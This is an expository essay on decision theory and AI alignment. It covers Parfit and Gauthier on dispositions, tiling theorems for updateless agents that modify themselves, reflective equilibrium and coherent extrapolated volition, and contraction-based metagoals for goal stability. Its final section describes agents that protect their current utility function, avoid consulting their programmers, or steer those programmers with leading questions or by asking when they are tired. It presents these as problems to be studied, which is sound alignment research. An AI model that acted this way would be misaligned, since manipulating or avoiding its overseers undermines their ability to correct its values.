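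Parfit tests this view with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. You have a bomb and have deliberately become someone who always carries out threats, so you can force me to work for you. I escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then you momentarily forget this and threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. My disposition was worth acquiring, but if I act on it now, we both die.

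Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. According to Parfit, Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Under this requirement, I could reconsider once I saw that the disposition would kill me. But Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved my life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has then been good for me overall, so the revised view still implies that I should die rather than hand over the coconut.

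A further revision would require the disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting. This deals with the coconut case but removes most of what Gauthier wanted to defend. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement but may no longer help them when the time comes to keep it. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, being a one-boxer is worth $1,000 less than being a two-boxer once the predictor has filled the boxes, so this version of Gauthier's view gives the same advice as causal decision theory.

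Gauthier also held that the drugged parent's behaviour is rational, because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. Parfit answers by supposing that the robber sees the parent take the drug and knows what it does. If the parent then burns their own manuscripts because they want to preserve them, this achieves nothing, yet it still comes from an advantageous disposition. Gauthier could reasonably limit the view to people who are following a principle, which a drugged person is not. This would exclude the manuscript case but not the coconut case, where the person ignores threats on principle.

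Gauthier's argument about nuclear deterrence may be stronger. It can be rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention may prevent an attack. David Lewis agreed but denied that retaliation itself would be rational. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit objects that the policy's success depends on the intention, and that the actions are only an unwelcome side effect. Newcomb's problem fits this description, since the predictor responds to what kind of agent you are, and the million would still be there if you unexpectedly took both boxes.

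Gauthier later gave up the assumption that causes the difficulty. According to Hurley's review of Gauthier's *Rational Deliberation* (2022), Gauthier came to reject as a "dogma" the idea that an individual action is rational only if it maximises. He instead asks whether people's choices together lead to an outcome that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another. By this standard, two rational players show heads. This avoids Parfit's argument about S and B, because a maximising theory no longer has to recommend its own replacement, but Gauthier then has to defend the new standard directly.

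### Whether a theory must recommend itself

Lewis and Parfit can both be right, because a method of belief and a theory of choice recommend different things. If an inductive method rates a rival as more accurate, it gives you a reason to think the rival's estimates are closer to the truth, so you can't accept the rating and go on believing the original estimates. But when causal decision theory recommends becoming a one-boxer, it implies only that the change will make you richer, which you can accept while still believing that two-boxing is the rational choice.

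Gauthier imagined a demon that rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon favours the belief that an action is rational only if the person doing it is named Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. You might have good reason to acquire this belief, but the reward wouldn't make it true. Even Gauthier agreed that such beliefs could be both false and worth having.

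The demon also shows why we shouldn't require a theory of choice to recommend itself in every situation. For any theory that gives weight to money, a rich enough demon could offer a reward for abandoning it, and the theory would then recommend its own replacement. The only theories that avoid this ignore the consequences of adopting them, such as a rule never to change one's rules, which always recommends itself however bad it is.

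A defender of the requirement could limit it to problems in which rewards depend on what agents would do, not on how they decide. This rules out the demon but not Newcomb's predictor, who gives the same reward to everyone expected to take one box, whatever their reasons. Updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that looks best before any observations, does well in such problems. Causal decision theory still fails the narrower test, though whether this counts against it depends on what we want a decision theory to do.

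Causal decision theory's failure to recommend itself proves little about which action is rational for someone standing in front of the boxes in Newcomb's problem. That person can't change the prediction, and a causal decision theorist can consistently wish they had been a different kind of person. If the question is which action is rational at that point, recommending itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory to be correct.

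The failure matters much more when we are deciding what kind of agent to build. In 100 such problems, one-boxers would collect about $99 million in total and two-boxers about $1.1 million. A designer who cares about the money should build one-boxers if the predictor has not yet examined them. Causal decision theory supports this conclusion, so it is useful for deciding what to build even though it is a bad theory to install in the agent. If the designer does install it in an agent that can rewrite itself, the agent will probably replace the theory as soon as it expects to meet a predictor, and the designer will need to know what the agent would choose instead.

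## Conditions under which an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged

A causal decision theorist who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has a reason to switch to another decision rule. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which an agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent seems to have no reason to rewrite itself, since it already behaves as the rewritten version would, but this is harder to prove. Demski knew of no tiling theorem for UDT when writing *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), and the ones that Demski and colleagues published in March 2025 are apparently the first.

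### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You know all this, and the coin has just landed heads.

Causal decision theory tells you to refuse, because paying now can only lose you $10. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is evidence for, gives the same advice. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

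$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45$$

dollars on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A follower of either theory would therefore want to commit to paying before the toss, and would modify itself to do so if it could. UDT evaluates the choice with the probabilities the agent had before it saw the coin, so it recommends paying, and the agent has nothing to change.

Parfit would say that it was rational to become someone who pays, but that handing over the $10 is still irrational. UDT doesn't allow this distinction. Demski and colleagues compare the theory to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all your possible selves. Someone looking at a coin that shows heads may well reply that the self who saw tails doesn't exist. The force of this reply depends largely on what the agent cares about. If it wants money only in whichever world turns out to be real, then the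 agent before the toss and the agent after it have different goals and disagree as two people might. If both want the highest total across the two outcomes, refusing to pay works against their shared goal.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves by keeping the standard of evaluation fixed. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues judges every later change by its original utility function, and an updateless agent also uses its original probabilities.

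An updateless agent can still use evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a variant in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. Suppose all ten land heads, which makes the next toss 11/12 likely to land heads. If Omega bases the reward on what you would do after seeing those ten tosses, paying is worthwhile only when the chance of heads is below 10/11. Here it would lose you about 83 cents on average, so under UDT you should refuse. But Omega might instead base the reward on how likely you were to pay overall, averaged over everything the practice tosses could have shown. Refusing after ten heads then lowers your chance of the $100 in all the other cases too, so under UDT you should pay regardless of what you saw. The agent therefore uses the evidence only when Omega's prediction takes it into account.

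### Two buttons and two versions of the theory

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. For an observation $o$, the policy $\pi^*$ prescribes

$$\pi^*(o) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big),$$

the action $a$ with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent responds to $o$ with $a$. The expectation uses the agent's prior $p$, the probabilities it starts with.

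This rule can go wrong when the payoff depends on a combination of choices. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to press again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. The agent knows these payments throughout. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to its other press being red, regardless of what it presses now. Pressing red is worth $5q$ and pressing green is worth $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds. If $q$ is 90% each time, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so the agent presses red twice and earns $5 when it could have earned $10.

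The trouble depends on the agent being able to tell the two tries apart. If they looked identical, one choice would settle both presses and UDT 1.0 would pick green. In 2010 Dai corrected the fault by having the agent choose its whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big).$$

This version, UDT 1.1, compares green-green with red-red directly and chooses green-green.

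Both definitions use $\pi^*$ to define $\pi^*$. Demski and colleagues note that quines resolve this circularity, as they did for the survival agent. This gives a definite program, but UDT 1.0 still has two stable outcomes in the button problem. The agent presses whichever button it expects itself to press, red or green, so either expectation turns out to be right. This is like Plato's status in the circular definition of G, except that here the prior decides between the answers.

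### What it means to trust a later self

Demski and colleagues say that one agent *trusts* another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different moments, or a person and a machine. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available, so an agent might trust its later self only because every available change would be bad. Tiling requires an agent to trust its later selves in this way.

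To compare an agent that modifies itself with one that doesn't, the paper pairs each self-modifying action with a pretence that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also go through the same motions without rewiring anything. Each self-modifying action also comes with a list of the responses it changes. The *effective policy* is the policy we get by replacing every self-modifying action with its pretence and writing those changes directly into the policy.

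For example, a robot's policy might be to solder in a circuit on Monday that makes it press green on Tuesday, when it would otherwise press red. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder on Monday and press green on Tuesday, which an observer could not tell apart from the original policy.

The procedure has to end with a single answer. This rules out endless chains of modifications and pairs of modifications that set the same response differently, so that the result depends on which comes first. Every modification must also be certain to work. However, the paper starts from a fixed list of actions and marks some of them as self-modifying, so it doesn't need an action for every possible policy. Everitt and colleagues had to deal with policies that no action could select.

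### Why the world has to be fair

Every tiling theorem needs some assumption that excludes worlds where agents are rewarded for modifying themselves. For example, if a robot is paid $10 for really soldering itself and nothing for pretending to, any robot that wants money will modify itself, however good its decision theory.

Demski and colleagues adopt Yudkowsky's restriction that a fair problem may reward or punish what agents do but not how they think. This is the restriction that ruled out the demon who pays people for their beliefs about rationality. Fining agents for walking east would be fair, since they can walk another way, but fining them for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. The *Policy Fairness* assumption formalizes this by requiring that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

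This allows more than the modification-independence that Everitt and colleagues assumed. Omega and Newcomb's predictor are both fair because what an agent would do is part of its effective policy. The survival agent's utility function is unfair because it distinguishes between programs that behave identically. So we can't use the theorems to determine whether an agent that values its framework for its own sake would keep it.

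The fairness condition excludes worlds that reward agents for leaving themselves unchanged as well as worlds that reward them for changing, so it doesn't assume that an agent will leave itself unchanged. But the condition may often fail in practice, since people and institutions reward each other for motives as well as conduct.

### Choosing everything at once

UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if Policy Fairness holds (Theorem 1). The proof compares any self-modifying policy with its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. Both have the same effective policy, so they have the same expected utility.

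Like the realistic agent, an updateless agent may still be indifferent to some changes to itself. It could replace its entire decision procedure with a table of the responses it would have given anyway. This would preserve its behaviour but not its framework, at least if a framework includes the rule for working out what to do.

Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because the agent picks all its responses in a single calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. Even if it repeats the calculation each time, it isn't reasoning about what another version of itself will do. The approach is also impractical. An agent with two options at each of 20 observations has 1,048,576 policies to compare, whereas UDT 1.0 compares two actions at a time. A realistic agent has to leave some of its thinking until later, so it needs a reason to trust thinking it hasn't done yet.

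UDT 1.0 postpones its thinking, but it can get stuck pressing red in the button problem. If the agent could press green now and also modify itself to press green next time, it would be guaranteed $10, so it would want to make the change. Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action from that policy to be at least as good as the action it would actually take. The button problem violates this assumption when the agent expects to press red, because green-green is the better policy but the agent values a single press of green at $1 and a press of red at $4.50.

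Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation, and so takes it. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good overall as its own policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the agent judges the effective policy's action at that observation to be at least as good as its own action. The effective policy's action involves no self-modification, so this contradicts the agent's strict preference.

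The proof is valid, but the agent's trust comes almost entirely from the Policy Coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". This is justificatory circularity, as in Reid's example of asking a man whether he is honest. We wanted to know why the agent should trust its decisions, but the theorem assumes that it already rates them highly.

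### A proof that uses the decision procedure

Theorem 3 replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about what the agent knows of its own reasoning. Suppose that the agent is choosing now and will face one other observation later. Let $V(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ now, and let $W(a,b)$ be the expected utility of doing $a$ now and $b$ later. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action $m$ changes exactly one response, to some other observation. Call the response that it forces $b_m$. This must not be a further self-modification.
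- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: taking $m$ is worth the same as pretending to take it, written $\hat{m}$, on the supposition that the agent will do $b_m$ later anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent values "doing whatever later action belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as the best pair it can name, even if it hasn't worked out which action that is.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
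- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose whatever action UDT 1.0 recommends.

Let $B_{\text{pair}}$ stand for "whatever later action belongs to the best pair" and $B_{\text{alone}}$ for "whatever later action looks best by itself". These are descriptions, and the agent may not know which actions fit them. With $a$ ranging over actions that don't modify the agent, the proof is a chain of six steps:

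$$\begin{aligned}
V(m) &= W(\hat{m}, b_m) && (1)\\
&\le \max_a W(a, b_m) && (2)\\
&\le \max_b \max_a W(a, b) && (3)\\
&\le \max_a W(a, B_{\text{pair}}) && (4)\\
&= \max_a W(a, B_{\text{alone}}) && (5)\\
&= \max_a V(a) && (6)
\end{aligned}$$

Step 1 follows from Fine-Grained Fairness. Step 2 holds because the pretence $\hat{m}$ is one of the actions that don't modify the agent, so the best of those is at least as good. Step 3 holds for the same reason, since $b_m$ is one of the possible later actions. Step 4 uses Faith in Joint Argmax to replace a particular later action with a description of one, then uses Action Coordination to swap that description for the other. Finally, the agent already knows that it will do whatever looks best by itself, so supposing this adds no information and the condition can be removed. The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best action that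 doesn't modify the agent.

The button problem shows why Action Coordination is necessary. If an agent expects to press red, red looks best for a single press, but the best pair of presses includes green, so step 5 fails. If its prior favours green, the best single press is also part of the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, required that learning one response never change which other response was best. The button problem violates that condition under any prior, because knowing that one press is red always makes red the best choice for the other.

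Fine-Grained Fairness is a stronger condition than it may appear. It treats fixing a later action now as equivalent to choosing it later, but the two choices can be evidence about different agents. Suppose eight neighbours reason much as an agent does today, but after a century of improvements only two will reason as it does by then. If the agent commits today to sharing its resources, that suggests all eight are doing the same, while deciding to share in a century would suggest this about only two. The commitment could therefore be worth much more, even though the later action is the same.

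### Valuing a choice before making it

The agent in Theorem 3 doesn't have to predict its later action and reaches its conclusion by reasoning about its own decision procedure, so the theorem comes much closer to describing real trust than the other two. Faith in Joint Argmax is still a demanding condition, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

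Suppose an agent must treat a damaged painting tomorrow. It estimates that wax would save the painting with a probability of 80% and varnish with a probability of 60%. It knows that it will use whichever treatment its calculation favours, but it hasn't done the calculation and is only 75% sure that the answer will be wax. If the result of the calculation tells it nothing further about the treatments, leaving the decision open is worth

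$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75.$$

Fixing the choice of wax today is worth 0.8, so the agent prefers to modify itself. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value its open decision at 0.8 or more. One defense of this requirement is that tomorrow's calculation will be more careful than today's estimate, so the agent should expect it to do better. This is often true, but it is a claim about how well the agent reasons, and the theorem assumes it.

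The assumption also permits overestimates. If the agent wrongly believed that its calculation was certain to save the painting, it would leave itself unchanged even when it would do better to settle on wax today. All the expected utilities in the theorem come from the agent's own prior, so the theorem gives conditions under which an agent judges that it should leave itself unchanged, but doesn't show whether that judgment is right.

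The argument is still somewhat circular, though less so than in Theorem 2. Steps 4 to 6 together amount to the claim that leaving itself alone is worth at least as much to the agent as the best pair of actions it could name, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that claim. But the proof divides the claim into parts that we can examine and try to weaken separately.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the faith condition. It lets the agent undervalue its later choice by up to $\varepsilon$, and shows that a self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. In the painting example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, exactly what the agent expects to gain by settling on wax. The paper then argues that if the agent faces its decision repeatedly, the average of these gaps shrinks to zero under further conditions on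 how the agent learns.

A small average gap may not be enough to stop an agent from changing itself. If the gap is 1 for the first ten rounds and 0 afterwards, the average over 1,000 rounds is only 0.01, but an agent that could change itself permanently in the third round would have done so. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any finite time it hasn't yet seen all the consequences. They therefore expect that Limited Self-Modification can become much less strict, but that realistic theorems will keep some restriction of this kind.

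### A prior that the agent would rather not keep

An updateless agent depends on its prior for as long as it exists, and if its computing power is limited, that prior will probably be bad. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation, so there is little reason to make commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as if it had updated on the results of its reasoning whenever that is an advantage, as it did with the practice tosses.

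One obstacle is that thinking doesn't supply observations in the ordinary sense, so the agent would have to treat its whole state of belief as its observation. But a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's probabilities on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to by then. In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat extends the inductor's beliefs to these long sentences, so that learning tomorrow's probabilities counts as an ordinary update. Today's probability must then equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which an ordinary inductor achieves only in the long run. For example, a probability of 0.4 today is consistent with a 40% chance that it will be 0.7 tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will be 0.2.

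But it is also consistent with complete certainty that the probability will stay at 0.4. An inductor with that certainty would satisfy Eisenstat's conditions, and when its beliefs later changed, it would observe something it had considered impossible. Further conditions are needed to exclude such cases, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture which ones would be enough for a tiling theorem. Demski's earlier work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

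LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* outlines a compromise in which the agent allows some changes to the probabilities it uses for evaluation, without fully updating on evidence. This would let the agent recover from a bad prior. But the compromise also brings back the problem that UDT avoided, because the agent needs a way to decide which changes to allow. If it decides using its original prior, mistakes in that prior can block the corrections. If it uses some other standard, its earlier self may have reason to prevent the change.

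Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modification is a special kind of action that always works. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the newer model gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which Demski considers an incremental improvement. This is more realistic because an agent can change itself without choosing to, like the Mars rover that damaged its computer on a rock.

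Demski has since moved away from the search for a perfect decision theory. A mentor page for the research programme MATS, *Abram Demski*, describes a project on agents that update. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents the progress of AI. The project aims to find out when one should trust the other. Since they start with different beliefs, neither can rely on the shared prior that kept the updateless agent's decisions consistent.

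### When two updateless agents meet

The theorems concern an agent's trust in itself, so they give little support to the hope, which people sometimes have, that very capable agents will avoid wasteful conflict just by being updateless. Two agents can each be content with their own policies and still do badly together.

Suppose two agents are dividing something worth 10. Each can either insist on most of it whatever happens or be flexible, which means sharing equally with another flexible agent and giving way to one that insists.

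| Agent's own policy | Other agent is flexible | Other agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 5 | 2 |
| Insist | 8 | 0 |

If an agent's prior gives a 60% chance that the other agent is flexible, insisting has an expected value of 4.8, compared with 3.8 for being flexible. Two agents with this prior will both insist and get nothing. Neither would regret its policy or rewrite itself, because each still evaluates its policy by that prior.

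A defender can reply that this underrates updatelessness. An updateless agent never has to avoid information, and it can choose a policy that responds to what it learns about the other agent. If the two knew they reasoned the same way, each could also treat its own choice as determining both choices. It would then compare 5 with 0 and choose to be flexible.

The reply works for agents that are sufficiently alike and know it. Otherwise, each must decide from its own prior how far to let its behaviour depend on the other's, and the same flexibility that prevents a collision also gives others an incentive to insist on their own terms. Agents with different priors may settle this differently, and no further updateless rule determines whose prior they should use. More intelligence may not help, since it makes each agent better at exploiting the other as well as at reaching agreements.

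## Values that stop changing when they approve of themselves

An updateless agent keeps its utility function and its prior fixed. Most people instead revise their values when they notice an inconsistency or hear a new argument, and they often think the revised values are better. Revision has to stop somewhere, and a natural place is where the person no longer wants to change anything. Their values are then a fixed point of the process. How much we can learn from this about those values depends on how many fixed points there are and what determines which one the process reaches.

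### Two processes of revision

The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known process of this kind in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, we start with considered judgements, which are moral opinions we form when we are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. We then look for principles that fit these judgements. Someone might believe both that we should maximise total happiness and that a sheriff must not hang an innocent person to prevent a riot. To resolve the conflict, they can restrict the principle or give up the judgement. They reach *reflective equilibrium* when their principles and judgements agree. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, they must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology.

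Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points". He accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that their initial judgements or the course of their reflection might affect which one they reach.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI carry out a similar process for humanity. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI predicts that this later Fred would be horrified by the murder, it leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew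 more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

People's volitions also determine how the AI should work out those volitions. The programmers write only an initial procedure, which works out what procedure people would prefer and can replace itself with the answer. Yudkowsky admits that different initial procedures might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each optimal by its own criterion. He doesn't mind this as long as people end up in a nice place to live. But that condition comes from outside the process, since every attractor would satisfy its own criterion.

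### A small error that decides the outcome

Stuart Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) that reflective equilibrium shares a weakness with several problems in AI safety, including agents that build dangerously different successors. You stop revising your morality when it is consistent and you have no urge to change it, so "the morality judges itself". You start from your initial values and hope that they will make the result good, but the definition of the result doesn't include them, so a terrible morality can also qualify.

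Errors are especially harmful in such a process because it stops at the first stable set of values it reaches. Armstrong's example is someone who tries to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. This is difficult, and dropping one of the two values makes it much easier. Once they have dropped it, they are unlikely to take it up again.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to freedom, and 1 − *w* the weight they give to preserving cultures. In each round they judge both values by the standards they already hold, so they multiply each weight by itself. They then rescale the results to add up to 1:

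$$w \;\to\; \frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

| Round | Starting from 0.55 | Starting from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The weight on freedom has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The balanced point, 0.5, is unstable because a small deviation from it roughly doubles each round. If an error at the start turns 0.55 into 0.45, the person ends up caring almost entirely about preserving cultures. An error of the same size after the third round would lower the weight from 0.83 to 0.73, and it would still climb towards 1. Someone who has reached 0 sees nothing wrong, and if a friend persuades them to raise the weight to 0.3, further reflection takes them back towards 0.

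The order of arguments can matter just as much. Suppose someone starts with *w* at 0.5 and hears an argument that raises it by 0.1. A round of revision then takes *w* to 0.69. An equally strong opposing argument lowers it to 0.59, and from there it rises towards 1. If the person hears the arguments in the opposite order, *w* falls towards 0. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises this possibility and adds that a person's conclusions might wander indefinitely among several alternatives as they revisit old arguments.

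Agreement between people is harder still. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community in which every agent reaches an equilibrium, and finds it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of them. This is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on agreement among billions of people. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge.

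Yudkowsky answers that if the AI can't predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open, and if their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should shut down safely. This is sensible when the AI is uncertain where reflection leads, but it doesn't help when reflection predictably leads to a bad outcome.

### Ways to avoid a bad end

Armstrong groups possible remedies into four classes. One is to reduce errors along the way, for example by solving the tiling problem. In the model, someone who starts at 0.55 is safe if their errors add up to less than 0.05 before the first round, but someone who starts at 0.501 needs far greater precision. Another is to specify all or most of the right values in advance, which leaves little for the process to do but requires the programmers to already know those values.

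A more modest approach is to limit how far the person's values can move from their starting point, much as designers might limit an AI's impact on the world. If the person may not move *w* more than 0.2 from where it began, neither value disappears. But the same limit would stop someone with terrible values from reforming.

The remaining option is to work out what bad end points have in common and avoid those features. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that revision should never make a morality less complex, which would prevent people from dropping a difficult value. Another commenter points out that someone with separate moral rules for each race has a more complex morality than someone who applies the same rules to everyone, so a ban on simplification would block a clear improvement. We need a moral judgement to tell a good simplification from a bad one, and the measure of complexity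 doesn't provide it.

Yudkowsky considers leaving this judgement to a person, a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. But people in 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000. Yudkowsky says that even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto can therefore block improvements to present values as well as corruption of them. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the AI should have a Last Judge, and says only that nobody should trust a procedure until they have seen that it works better than they do.

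Kaj Sotala, in a comment on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, doubts that values need to converge. If our values are adaptations to our surroundings, including our society, they will keep changing as long as those surroundings do, and no society has yet reached a final set. Sotala suggests asking what kind of process we want instead of where it should end. Another participant proposes that the world should not change faster than people's opinions of it, so that the people alive at any time get more or less what they want.

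This avoids the self-approving end point, but a long series of welcome changes could still lead to values the people at the start would have hated. It may also be hard to arrange. One reply argues that an inconsistent morality is unstable in an agent that can improve itself, so the agent may settle on fixed values whether or not anyone wants it to. People can also lose a value that is consistent with their others. Another comment gives the example of honouring one's ancestors, which most Westerners have largely given up. It took effort, and the ancestors were no longer alive to insist on it.

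### One fixed point for every start

We could also choose a revision rule with only one fixed point. Suppose the person replaces *w* with 0.5*w* + 0.2 in each round. From 0.55 they go to 0.475, 0.44 and 0.42, and from 0 they go to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. Both series approach 0.4, because the distance from 0.4 halves in every round. An initial error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0001 after ten rounds.

This is an example of the *contraction mapping theorem*. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between two points, and suppose that for some *c* below 1 a map *F* satisfies

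$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\, d(x, y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Then *F* has exactly one fixed point, and applying *F* repeatedly leads to it from any starting point, provided the space isn't missing any point that a sequence could close in on. There can't be two fixed points, because *F* would leave both in place instead of bringing them closer together.

The starting values then make no difference to the result. Someone who cares only about freedom and someone who cares only about preserving cultures both end up at 0.4. If the rule were 0.5*w* + 0.4, both would end up at 0.8. Each result is stable under its own rule, so we can't use self-approval to choose between the rules. Early errors are no longer dangerous, but whoever writes the rule decides the result, and any mistake in the rule persists. If the designer writes 0.21 where 0.2 was correct, the end point moves from 0.4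 to 0.42, a shift twice as large as the mistake.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, uses the theorem to design *metagoals*, which are goals about how an agent's other goals should change. Goertzel expects an advanced AI to find ways around any part of itself that its designers make unchangeable, so the agent has to want stability. It spends most of its time on its ordinary goals *G*, but it also tries to make each change to them smaller than the one before:

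$$d(G(t+N),\, G(t)) < c\, d(G(t),\, G(t-N)),$$

where *N* is the time between changes and *c* is below 1. With *c* = 0.5 and a first change of 0.05, all the later changes together add up to less than 0.05. An agent that always meets this condition will therefore settle down, and won't go far after its first change.

However, the condition compares successive steps on one path, while the theorem compares paths from different starts. Suppose two people follow the squaring rule but make each change just under half the size of the last. The one who starts at 0.55 moves to 0.60 and settles near 0.65, while the one who starts at 0.45 settles near 0.35. Both satisfy the metagoal, but the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.3. Neither has reached values that approve of themselves, since the squaring rule would keep revising both if the metagoal didn't slow them down.

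Goertzel also argues that the metagoal would make the agent's whole development a contraction on average, so that its behaviour would settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it started. The example shows that this doesn't follow from the metagoal alone. Goertzel presents the argument as heuristic and says it could fail if the agent gives the metagoal too little attention or later works around it, if random shocks are too strong, if the measure of distance leaves out something important, or if there are several stable sets of goals. Even if the argument succeeds, continuing disturbances would keep the goals moving slightly. With the rule 0.5*w* + 0.2 and a random error of up to 0.01 in each round, *w* would end up within 0.02 of 0.4 but might not settle on one value.

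Another of Goertzel's metagoals lets goals keep changing but limits how fast they change. Goals can still move far under this limit, since an agent that moves *w* by 0.01 per round can go from 0 to 1 in 100 rounds. Goertzel supports one version with Schauder's theorem, under which a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. Such a map may have more than one, and the squaring rule, which is such a map on the numbers from 0 to 1, has three.

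Goertzel suggests that agents combine these metagoals and allow themselves larger changes after failing to achieve their goals for a long time. But none of the conditions depends on what the goals are, so an agent that wants to burn books can meet those conditions as easily as one that wants to preserve books.

### An agent that influences what it will value

An agent that can predict how its values will change may try to influence the result. Under the squaring rule, someone at 0.49 needs a push of only 0.02 to end up near 1 instead of 0. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studies this problem in agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent might ask leading questions, or wait to ask until the person is tired.

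Armstrong's example, from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. It gives each possibility a 50% probability. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Each cake is worth 1 if cakes are right, and each death is worth 1 if deaths are right. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

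If the agent asks, it will do whatever the answer favours. If it judges those later actions by its present, undecided values, it expects asking to be worth half of 0.5 plus half of 1.5, or 1, so it doesn't ask. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its utility function for a similar reason. If the agent instead judges each outcome by the values it would have learned by then, asking is worth half of 1 plus half of 3, or 2, so it asks.

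This correction isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer.

Armstrong's solution is a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*:

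$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

Here *P*(*C*(*u*)) is the probability that the utility function *u* is correct, and the condition must hold for every *u* and every action *a*. No action can then shift the agent's values in a direction the agent can predict. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value only cakes, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

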